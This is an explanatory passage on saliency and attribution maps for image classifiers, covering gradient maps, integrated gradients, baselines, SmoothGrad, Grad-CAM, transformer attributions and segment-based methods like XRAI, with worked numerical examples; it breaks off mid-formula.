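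One of their tests used 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits and a classifier that separates twos from eights. The classifier, a support vector machine, outputs only a decision, not a probability, so there was nothing to differentiate. They fitted a second, smoother classifier to imitate its decisions and computed the gradients from that one. The two classifiers disagreed on only 2% of the test digits. For some twos, the explanation vector highlighted the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an eight.

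Another test shows why explaining each example separately can be useful. A classifier predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of ten substructures known to be toxic had mostly positive gradients, as a chemist would expect. One of these, the epoxide group, had gradients just below zero when the compound was a steroid. This matches what chemists already knew, that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic. A single ranking of substructures for all compounds would have hidden this exception.

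Baehrens and colleagues used gradients of class probabilities and kept their signs, whereas Simonyan and colleagues used gradients of class scores and dropped the signs. Both methods describe how a slight change to the input would affect the classifier's output.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient map shows which pixels would change the class score most if they were altered slightly. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that detects cars. The gradient shows which changes would make the image more or less like a car, but it doesn't explain what makes the image a car, which is probably what we wanted to know.

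A pixel's sensitivity is how much the score changes when the pixel changes, and its contribution is the part of the current score that comes from it. The two can differ even for a linear score. Suppose the score is 0.1*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are pixel values, and the picture has *a* = 10 and *b* = 0. The gradients are 0.1 and 1, so a saliency map ranks *b* first. This is the correct ranking for sensitivity, because raising *b* slightly changes the score ten times as much as raising *a* by the same amount. But the entire score of 1 comes from *a*.

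*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show why both quantities are useful. Each dollar in the first will be worth $1.05 in ten years, and each dollar in the second will be worth $10. Someone with new money should put it in the second. But if that person already has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first will supply $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Ranking the investments by rate of return would wrongly identify the second as the larger source of the $115,000.

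In the digit experiment, the pixels that would complete an eight were blank. A gradient map can be bright there, but a viewer who sees a bright patch will usually look for something in the photograph underneath it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) encourages this reading by describing a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". It would be more accurate to say that altering the pixel would change the network's output.

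### Multiplying the gradient by the input

A simple way to estimate a pixel's contribution is to multiply its gradient by its value. In the example above, this correctly gives *a* 0.1 × 10 = 1 and *b* 1 × 0 = 0. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) used this "gradient times input" to improve saliency maps, and explained it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

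Montavon and colleagues show that the products add up exactly to the class score in ReLU networks without biases, the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums. Doubling every pixel value in such a network doubles the score. The score therefore rises in a straight line from zero as the image is scaled up from all zeros to its actual values, and the gradient at the actual image accounts for the whole score. The toy classifier from the first section, a ReLU applied to 3*a* − 2*b*, has this property. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the products are 3 and −2, which add up to the score of 1.

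A bias breaks the equality. If the score is a ReLU applied to *a* − 1, then *a* = 3 gives a score of 2, but the gradient is 1, so the gradient times *a* is 3. The multiplication also doesn't help where the score has levelled off, because a gradient of zero gives a product of zero whatever the pixel's value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) tries to solve this problem, which is called saturation.

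Multiplying by the input also assumes that zero means "nothing there", but what zero means depends on how the programmer encodes the image. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black is 0, the product is zero everywhere on a black ball against a white background, so the map can never highlight the ball. In the network of Simonyan and colleagues, zero stands for the average training image, so the multiplication would hide any pixel that matched the average.

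Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that this convention can change the map. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0, adjusting the biases in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output and gradients for every digit, but gradient times input produces different maps for them.

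Suppose the gradient at one pixel is 2. In the first encoding, a white stroke has the value 1 and a black background has the value 0, so the products are 2 and 0. In the second encoding, the values are 0 and −1, so the products are 0 and −2. The map now marks the background as important instead of the stroke, although the classification has not changed. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted each pixel by a different amount to make the map show a picture they had chosen, such as a hand-drawn cat. Neither kind of shift affects the plain gradient, because it is not multiplied by the pixel's value.

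Arguably, every claim about contribution needs some comparison, and zero is as good as any other. Ancona and colleagues take roughly this position. They note that the class scores for an all-zero input are often close to zero, which makes it a reasonable choice, "although arbitrary". A map of contributions is therefore incomplete unless its maker says what the pixels were compared with. A gradient map doesn't need a baseline, but it only describes the effect of small changes.

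The multiplied maps usually look sharper, which can also mislead. If the gradient is 0.5 everywhere in a region where white pixels of value 1 meet black pixels of value 0, the product is 0.5 on the white side and 0 on the black side. The map then shows a crisp edge that comes entirely from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues raise this concern and present results with and without the multiplication.

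### What the absolute value hides

If a pixel's red, green and blue gradients are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4, reducing its green would raise the class score. If they are 0.9, 0 and 0, adding red would raise it. The map shows only the largest absolute gradient, so both pixels receive 0.9 and the viewer cannot tell which colour mattered or in which direction.

Keeping only the largest number also ignores how the colours combine. If the three gradients are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, making the pixel slightly brighter in all three colours has a large effect on the score. If they are 0.9, −0.9 and 0, the same change has almost no effect. The map shows 0.9 for both. Other rules give different values. Montavon and colleagues add the squares of the gradients, which gives 1.01 for the pixel in the earlier example, while adding the signed gradients gives −0.3. Two pictures labelled "saliency map" may therefore differ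 even if they come from the same network and photograph.

The most serious loss is that the map no longer distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. In a photograph of a dog next to a cat, the cat may lower the "dog" score. A map for "dog" could then be bright over both animals, and a viewer might conclude that the classifier had mistaken part of the cat for a dog. Ancona and colleagues left Simonyan and colleagues' maps out of their comparison for this reason. They found evidence against a class in their own tests on digits, where covering certain pixels raised the class's score.

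Restoring the minus signs would not be enough to recover this distinction. The sign of a gradient shows whether a brighter pixel would raise the score, which depends on the object's colour as well as its class. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a classifier that recognises balls would have positive gradients for a white ball on a dark background and negative ones for a dark ball on a bright background, although both are evidence for "ball". They found the sign informative for digits that are always white on black, but got clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs by discarding it.

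The sign of gradient times input is meant to show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, but on large networks it is often wrong. Ancona and colleagues tested this method and three related ones on Inception V3, a successor of GoogLeNet, and found that all four were poor at predicting the direction of a pixel's effect.

### Why raw maps look speckled

Gradient maps of photographs usually consist of scattered bright dots, denser around the object but with many elsewhere. A few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that the map may look almost black unless one caps these values before displaying it.

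The dots might mark pixels that the classifier really does depend on. Smilkov and colleagues could not rule this out, but they suspected that the gradient fluctuates too quickly to be informative at a single point. To check, they gradually added faint noise to a photograph and recorded the three gradients of one pixel at each step. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image correctly, but the gradients changed considerably. To reduce this fluctuation, they average the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

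Max-pooling is one source of such jumps. Suppose a pooling step receives the values 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. It outputs 0.51, and in the backward pass the whole gradient goes to the position that supplied that value. If the first value rises to 0.52, the whole gradient moves to the first position. Average pooling would give each position a quarter of the gradient in both cases.

Filters that skip positions also leave a pattern in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) illustrates this with an image of 16 by 16 identical pixels and a filter of 2 by 2 weights, three of them 1 and the fourth −1. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so it multiplies each pixel by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 at three pixels of every 2 by 2 block and −1 at the fourth, which makes a regular pattern even though the image is blank. Taking absolute values would hide the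 pattern here, but not if the weights differed in magnitude.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of a ResNet-50. The amount jumped at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained copy of the network, so at least part of the speckle is unrelated to what the network has learned. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the fine detail. They also filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and used what remained to predict how the score responds to small changes in the image. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, which suggests that the speckle carries little information.

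In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) attribute the noise to irrelevant features that the network passes on. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and trained a classifier on the result. The patch contained no information about the class, but the saliency maps were not blank there. Kim and colleagues conclude that such maps can be "untruthful". That criticism seems unfair, since the network may well have reacted slightly to the patch, and a map of sensitivity should then show it. The experiment does refute the common belief that a bright pixel must hold something useful for recognising the object.

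Researchers have not settled how much of the speckle each cause explains. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. The answer probably varies between networks, because training also affects the maps. Kim and colleagues cite several reports that networks trained to resist adversarial examples have much cleaner gradient maps than ordinary networks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) builds on this by changing the training instead of the formula for the map.

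## How did later methods produce cleaner maps, and what did that change?

Training a classifier differently can give cleaner gradient maps, but someone who wants to explain an existing classifier usually can't retrain it. Most researchers therefore left the network alone and changed how the map is calculated. This also changed what the map measures, so the cleaner maps are not just sharper versions of the original ones.

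### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which part of a photograph had activated a channel. They used a DeconvNet, which starts from a single activation, with all the others in that layer set to zero, and runs the classifier's steps in reverse towards the pixels. Where the classifier kept only the largest value in a neighbourhood, the DeconvNet puts the value it is passing back at the position that largest value came from. It then replaces negative values with zero and applies flipped versions of the layer's filters.

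The result looks like a small piece of the photograph. The photographs that most activated one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the DeconvNet pictures showed grass in the background of each. Zeiler and Fergus also found repetitive artefacts in the second layer, which they traced to first-layer filters that moved four pixels at a time. A network with smaller filters that moved two pixels at a time didn't have these artefacts and classified more accurately.

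Simonyan and colleagues showed that the DeconvNet procedure differs from computing a gradient only at the ReLUs. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the returning signal if its input was positive in the forward pass. In a DeconvNet, it passes the signal if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both conditions and named the result guided backpropagation.

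Suppose three ReLUs had the inputs 2, −1 and 3 in the forward pass, and the signals −4, 5 and 6 return to them.

| Method | Signals that get through | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Those whose ReLU had a positive input | −4, 0, 6 |
| DeconvNet | Positive ones | 0, 5, 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive ones whose ReLU had a positive input | 0, 0, 6 |

The −4 reflects a real effect, since a slightly higher input to the first ReLU would lower the class score. The second ReLU is off, so a slight change to its input would have no effect, but the DeconvNet still passes the 5 back. Guided backpropagation drops both numbers. Springenberg and colleagues deliberately discarded negative signals because these come from units that reduce the activation being explained. They acknowledge that neither a DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

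"Striving for Simplicity" introduced guided backpropagation and tested it on a network without max-pooling. A DeconvNet relies on the positions of the maxima recorded during max-pooling, so it produced no recognisable structure from this network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation worked with or without pooling, and its pictures were much sharper than gradient maps.

### Where the sharpness comes from

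Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this sharpness comes largely from the input image. They claimed that guided backpropagation and DeconvNets partly reconstruct that image, regardless of which class the map is meant to explain.

A small example with an untrained network shows how this can happen. The input is a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0), and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two filters respond positively to the patch and the other two negatively. The network has two copies of each filter, one receiving a returning signal of 1 and the other −1. To get back to the pixels, we multiply each filter by whatever signal gets through its ReLU and add the results.

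The gradient uses both copies of the first two filters, and their opposite signals cancel to give (0, 0). The DeconvNet uses one copy of all four filters, which also add up to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation uses one copy of (1, 1) and one of (1, −1), which add up to (2, 0). This is the original patch at twice the brightness, although the network has learned nothing.

With random filters the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise. Nie and colleagues proved that in a network with one layer of random filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image given enough filters, while the other two methods return noise. Adding max-pooling makes a DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation, because the position with the largest value in a neighbourhood nearly always had a positive input.

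The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, because their filters are not random. Early filters, for example, respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges tend to disappear from the picture. Nie and colleagues therefore also tested a trained VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. For each of 10,000 images, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes, and the two maps differed far more with the plain gradient than with the other methods. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, the gradient map changed a lot but the other two maps hardly changed.

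Large differences between gradient maps do not prove that the maps show the evidence for a class. Nie and colleagues also measured large differences in an untrained VGG-16, and any two noisy pictures will differ. The result for guided backpropagation is more informative, because a map that stays the same for "dog" and "cat" cannot explain why the classifier chose one over the other. Later researchers developed this kind of check into tests that randomise a network's weights.

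In trained networks, these pictures show which parts of the photograph activated the convolutional layers, which is close to what Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know. Nie and colleagues therefore go a little too far in claiming that the pictures are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. But a part of the photograph that strongly activates a channel does not necessarily have much effect on the class score. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the most active fifth-layer channel responded to text on a car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the wheel was covered.

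### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient also misses evidence when the output has saturated, or levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so both the gradient map and gradient times input give *x* no importance. Yet setting *x* to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

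*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes how the output of Inception V4, a convolutional image classifier, changes as a photograph gradually emerges from a black image. The output for the correct class rises early and then stays almost flat, so a gradient computed at the finished photograph describes only the flat part.

Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the gradients along the whole way. For a picture *x* and a baseline *x*′, the importance of pixel *i* is

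(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

The integral is the average gradient of the output *F* with respect to the pixel as the picture changes steadily from the baseline to the photograph. The first factor is the total change in the pixel. In the example, with a baseline of 0, *x* changes by 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of this change and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5 and the importance of *x* is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

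This equals *f*(2) − *f*(0) because the method has a property called completeness, which means that the importances of all the pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. Completeness also lets us check the computation. A program can add up gradients at only a limited number of points, usually between 20 and 300. If the total is far from the difference in output, the program needs more points.

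Wang and colleagues note that, with a baseline of zero, the method gives the same map as gradient times input in networks where scaling up the input scales up the output in proportion, such as ReLU networks without biases. The example above saturates only because it contains constants.

Completeness fixes the sum of the pixels' attributions but not how that sum is divided among them. Suppose the output is the smaller of two pixel values, *a* and *b*, the baseline is 0 for both, and the picture has *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. On the straight path from baseline to picture, *a* is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives *a* the entire output of 1. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the pixels from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over every order. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second pixel is switched, so each pixel gets half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep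 Networks* describes preferring either answer as "somewhat subjective".

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight path with one that introduces the least important features first. In an example photograph of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths also satisfy completeness but may break symmetry, the requirement that two pixels with the same values and interchangeable roles receive equal importance. The original Integrated Gradients paper argued that only the straight path always preserves symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, and they give different sets of requirements that only Integrated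 Gradients satisfies. Such proofs help a user choose between methods only if the user accepts the requirements.

### Choosing a baseline

In the one-pixel example, a baseline of 0.5 gives *x* an importance of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 or 3 gives it 0. All of these are correct, because an integrated-gradients map only explains why the output for the photograph differs from the output for the chosen baseline.

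The original paper recommends a black image for object recognition, since it contains no objects and produces an output close to zero. A low output isn't enough to make a good baseline. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope so that its output for "elephant" is zero, but a map that used this photograph as its baseline would partly reflect the alterations. A black baseline also gives black pixels no importance, as gradient times input does. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal.

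*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin. Melanomas are often dark, so with that baseline the method would give almost no importance to the pixels that suggest cancer, which could mislead a doctor.

Changing the baseline introduces other biases. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, the map will favour fine detail, because blurring hardly changes areas of uniform colour. If it is random noise, some pixels will happen to match the photograph and appear dark in the map. Using the image whose pixel values are furthest from the photograph's avoids such matches, but that image contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it can hardly represent an absence of information.

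Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), averages the importances over many baselines taken from a dataset. If the baselines in the one-pixel example are 0 and 1, the importances are 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5, so the pixel no longer gets zero importance just because it matches one baseline. However, someone still has to choose the dataset, and that choice can affect the map. A scan compared with healthy scans could produce a different map from the same scan compared with photographs of furniture.

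### Passing the score down layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to their contributions to the weighted sum. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to its sum, the inputs receive 3 and 1. The procedure continues down to the pixels and doesn't need a path of intermediate pictures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes methods of this kind by their conservation rule, which specifies the quantity the method passes on.

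*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* criticises LRP because it can produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every input. LRP depends on how a network arranges its calculations, whereas a gradient depends only on the output. This is a serious flaw if the map is meant to explain the classifier's behaviour. It matters less to researchers who want to understand how one network reaches its answer, because the arrangement is part of what they want to explain.

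With so many choices, disagreement between maps is normal. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two disagreeing explanations is correct, because each rests on different assumptions. That seems right for two integrated-gradients maps with different baselines, but it does not justify every use of a map. The tests on VGG-16 contradict the claim that a guided backpropagation picture is evidence for one particular class.

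### Averaging over noisy copies

Integrated gradients deals with saturation, but its maps are still speckled. SmoothGrad, the averaging method that Smilkov and colleagues devised to reduce speckle, makes *n* copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradient maps *M*:

(1/*n*) × [*M*(*x* + noise₁) + … + *M*(*x* + noiseₙ)].

In the max-pooling example from the previous section, the whole gradient went to the largest of four nearly equal values. If the noise added to these values is much larger than the differences between them, each position will have the largest value in about a quarter of the noisy copies. The averaged map therefore gives each position about a quarter of the gradient, as average pooling would.

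Smilkov and colleagues got good maps when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. They inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation was sometimes sharper but often failed when the background was uniform, which was where SmoothGrad helped most. In photographs with two objects, SmoothGrad also seemed to separate the maps for the two classes best, and guided backpropagation worst.

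Because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average score, a SmoothGrad map shows how the class score, averaged over many noisy copies of the photograph, would respond to a slight change in each pixel. This averaging can hide features that affect the score for the original photograph. If a classifier relies on a fine texture that the noise destroys, the texture may fade from the map. A pixel with a gradient of 3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half will have an average of 0, although the classifier is sensitive to it in every copy.

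SmoothGrad doesn't remove saturation either. In the one-input example at *x* = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would almost never bring *x* below 1, so the averaged gradient would still be close to zero. SmoothGrad can be combined with integrated gradients to address both problems, and Smilkov and colleagues found that this made the maps more coherent. But they chose the amount of noise by eye, and the best amount varied from image to image. Their evidence shows that averaging makes maps easier to read, but it doesn't establish that averaging makes them more faithful.

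Another approach, XRAI, adds up the importances within segments of the image so that isolated bright pixels matter less.

### Maps from a late layer

A map can also avoid pixel-level speckle by using activations from a late layer, where a channel may respond to something like a dog's face. Zhou and colleagues did this with class activation mapping (CAM) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM works for networks that end in global average pooling, which replaces each channel of the last convolutional layer with its mean over all positions. The class score is then a weighted sum of these means.

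For example, a last layer might have two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. The first channel responds to dog faces and has an activation of 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The second responds to whiskers and has an activation of 2 at both bottom positions and 0 at the top. The mean of each channel is 1. If the weights for "dog" are 3 and −1, the score for "dog" is 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2.

CAM applies the weights before taking the mean. Three times the first grid minus the second grid gives 12 and 0 in the top row and −2 and −2 in the bottom row. The mean of these four numbers is again 2. The map therefore divides the class score exactly among the grid positions, apart from any constant the network adds at the end. Each class has its own weights and so its own map.

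Many networks have further layers after the last convolutional one, so they have no single weight for each channel. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, calculates a substitute for each channel by taking the gradient of the class score with respect to each of the channel's activations and averaging over all positions. In the example, raising any one activation of the first channel by 1 raises the channel's mean by 1/4 and the score by 3/4, so the weight is 3/4. The second channel's weight is −1/4. The weighted sum is 3 and 0 in the top row and −0.5 and −0.5 in the bottom row, which is the CAM map divided by four.

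Grad-CAM then replaces negative values with zero, leaving only the 3 at the top left, so a viewer can no longer see that the whiskers counted against "dog". Averaging can lose even more in networks where the gradient varies across positions. If a channel's gradients at two positions are 2 and −2, its weight is zero and the channel vanishes from the map. This happens even if the channel is active only at the first position, where a stronger response would raise the score.

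Grad-CAM maps usually show soft, rounded patches because they are enlarged from a small grid. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 6 by 6 grid after the last pooling step. A map from that grid has 36 values, each covering about 37 by 37 pixels of the photograph. To make an overlay, a program enlarges the grid and blends smoothly between neighbouring values. Because this blending creates the soft edges, the outline of a bright patch doesn't show the exact shape of the evidence.

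The positions in such a map are also uncertain. Each convolutional layer combines values from a window of the previous layer, so a late activation depends on a much larger part of the photograph than the square it covers in the overlay. A bright square over a dog's ear may reflect a response to the whole head. The map shows where in the late layer the evidence for a class appeared, which is often what a viewer wants to know, but not which pixels produced it.

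Selvaraju and colleagues tried to make maps both precise and class-specific by multiplying Grad-CAM's map by the guided backpropagation picture. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows crisp details within the area that matters for the class. If Nie and colleagues are right, many of these details appear because they are prominent in the photograph, and may not be what distinguishes the class.

### Maps for vision transformers

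Each patch token in a vision transformer corresponds to a region of the photograph. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 photograph becomes a 14 by 14 grid, so any map that gives each token one value will be coarse. Pixel gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad still work, since one can compute the gradient of a transformer's class score in the usual way.

As the first section explained, attention weights are not attributions, although they are convenient to use because the network has already calculated them. Suppose one patch has an attention weight of 0.8 and another has 0.2, and that at full weight the first would add 0.1 to the class score and the second would add 5. If the rest of the calculation is a simple sum, the patches contribute 0.08 and 1, so the second has more than twelve times the effect of the first with a quarter of the attention.

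Information can also bypass attention. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* made this point about an older kind of text network, in which a word could influence the output through the network's memory as well as through attention. In a transformer, each layer adds the mixture it computes to the token from the previous layer, so part of the token's content skips the attention step.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed these problems in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). Each layer of a transformer has several heads, which calculate separate sets of attention weights in parallel. For every weight, the method multiplies a relevance value, obtained with a form of LRP, by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero and averages the results over the heads. To account for information that bypasses attention, it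 then adds a connection from each token to itself. This produces a table for each layer, and the method multiplies these tables together to calculate how strongly each patch is connected to the token used for classification.

The map is specific to a class, unlike raw attention, because it uses the gradient. But the method discards negative products, much as Grad-CAM discards negative values, so the map leaves out evidence against the class. The final values also don't add up to the class score, so a patch with twice the value did not necessarily contribute twice as much.

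Recent designs avoid this kind of reconstruction by having the classifier compute each patch's contribution as part of the class score. An earlier convolutional network by Springenberg and colleagues worked in a similar way. Its last convolutional layer has one 6 by 6 channel for each of the 1,000 classes, and each class score is the average of the 36 values in that class's channel. The "dog" channel is therefore a map of contributions to the "dog" score. A transformer can do the same by computing a class score from each patch's final token and averaging the scores.

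These contributions add up exactly and don't require choosing a baseline or a backward rule. But they belong to the final tokens, and by the last layer attention has mixed information from across the photograph into each one. A high "husky" score at a patch of snow could mean that the classifier uses the snow, or that the token for that patch contains information about the dog beside it.

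## How is a saliency map turned into segments?

A gradient map is a scatter of bright dots, and a Grad-CAM map is a blurry patch. Neither outlines the objects in the picture, so readers have to judge by eye how much of the brightness falls on, say, a dog and how much on the grass around it. Since 2013, researchers have tried to calculate this instead by combining the classifier with a segmenter, a separate program that divides the picture into regions.

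### Growing an object from its brightest pixels

Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to find objects for the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet contest. They thought a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so keeping only the brightest pixels could miss the rest of the dog. They therefore used the map to learn the object's colours, then used those colours to find the whole object.

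Their program fits a model of foreground colours to the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency, and a model of background colours to the 30% with the lowest. The remaining 65% affect neither model. GraphCut, a segmentation program, then labels every pixel as foreground or background, based on how well the pixel's colour fits each model. It also tends to give neighbouring pixels of similar colour the same label. Their program then keeps only the largest connected block of foreground pixels.

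Suppose the gradient map is bright over the head of a brown dog. GraphCut will probably add the body, because it is also brown and touches the head, even if the gradients there are close to zero. If the dog is lying on a brown sofa, GraphCut may add part of the sofa too. The last step would remove a second dog on the other side of the room. The finished segment can contain many pixels that were not bright in the gradient map, so it is a guess about where the object is, not a map of what influenced the class score.

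This method located objects fairly well. The contest required rectangles, so Simonyan and colleagues drew one around the segment for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. For 46.4% of the test images, none of the five guesses had both the right class and a well-placed rectangle. The winning entry, which learned from images with marked object positions, had an error of 29.9%. Their own entry from the year before also learned from marked positions and had an error of 50.0% on the same data. The network's five guesses missed the correct class for only 17.7% of validation images, so badly placed rectangles probably caused most of the 46.4% error.

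### Scoring segments with a pixel map

A program can also divide the picture first and then use the saliency map to give each segment a value. The result depends on how it combines the pixels. Take a picture of 16 pixels, four of which belong to an object:

| | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency of the pixels | 8, 6, 2, 0 | 2 for each of 12 pixels |
| Sum | 16 | 24 |
| Mean | 4 | 2 |

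The background is more important when saliency is summed over each segment, and the object is more important when it is averaged. Both calculations are valid. The sum measures a segment's total saliency, which favours large segments, while the mean measures how concentrated the saliency is, which favours small segments with a few bright pixels.

The mean also depends on where the segmenter draws the boundaries, even when the classifier and the pixel map stay the same. If it divides the object into a head with saliencies 8 and 6 and a body with 2 and 0, their means are 7 and 1, and the body ranks below the background. If it joins the object to four background pixels, the mean of the combined segment is 3.

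*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses another rule, which keeps a superpixel if a large enough share of its pixels reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 6 and a required share of 50%, the rule keeps the object in the example picture and drops the background. With a threshold of 2 and a required share of 80%, it keeps the background and drops the object, because only three of the object's four pixels (75%) reach the threshold. The method uses the highest threshold at which the classifier, given only the remaining superpixels, still makes its original prediction.

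Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, tried to make the result less dependent on any single division of the picture. Their program segments the photograph six times at different scales, which gives a large pool of overlapping candidates. It widens each one by five pixels, because the boundaries tend to follow edges in the photograph and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. For the pixel map it uses integrated gradients with a black and a white baseline. It selects the segment with the highest mean attribution, then the segment whose remaining pixels have the highest mean, and continues until it has covered the picture. (For their published results, Kapishnikov and colleagues used a variant that includes the area already selected in the mean.)

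Segments are ranked in the order they are selected, so a user can choose to see any top percentage of the picture. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% shows one bird and the top 10% shows both.

XRAI keeps the signs of the attributions. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" attributions included positive and negative pixels on both animals, but their sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that sums over regions are therefore more reliable than single pixels, and they support this with a simulation using random functions of two pixels that mattered equally at the chosen input. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel zero attribution, but the two attributions always added up to the correct total.

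This simulation only weakly supports using regions, because its two pixels made up the whole image, and completeness guarantees the total attribution only for a whole image. The cat and dog example is better evidence, though it is only one photograph.

In tests on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, XRAI scored 0.836 for localisation, compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for the pixel map that XRAI starts from. Kapishnikov and colleagues also blurred photographs, sharpened the areas that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the class probability recovered. On this test, XRAI scored 0.749 on one network and 0.720 on another, close to Grad-CAM's 0.760 and 0.703. The pixel map alone scored 0.575 and 0.601, so grouping the pixels helped. XRAI clearly outperformed Grad-CAM only in localisation, where it benefits from segments that follow the outlines of objects regardless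 of what the classifier does.

Averaging can also lose information when positive and negative values cancel. Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise whether a patient had received a contrast agent before a lung scan. They averaged several kinds of pixel map over XRAI's segments and compared the highest-ranked segments with the areas that an expert considered relevant. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, the best overlap was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dropping the minus signs before averaging raised it to 0.63, but lowered the best overlap for expected gradients from 0.55 to 0.42.

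The segments come from the scan, not the pixel map, so one segment can contain clusters of both positive and negative values. Two pixels with values of 5 and −5 have a mean of 0, but their absolute values have a mean of 5. Whether they should cancel depends on whether a negative value is evidence against the class. For most of the methods in this study, negative values apparently weren't, since covering the pixels with the lowest signed values quickly made the classifier less accurate. Brocki and colleagues suggest segmenting the pixel map instead of the scan, or replacing the mean with another statistic.

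### Tables of named segments

XRAI's segments have no names, so its results for a hundred photographs remain a hundred separate pictures. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, add names and collect the results in Segment Attribution Tables. For each named segment, they calculate

*ā* = (1/*Z*) × Σ *M*(*x*, *y*) *A*(*x*, *y*).

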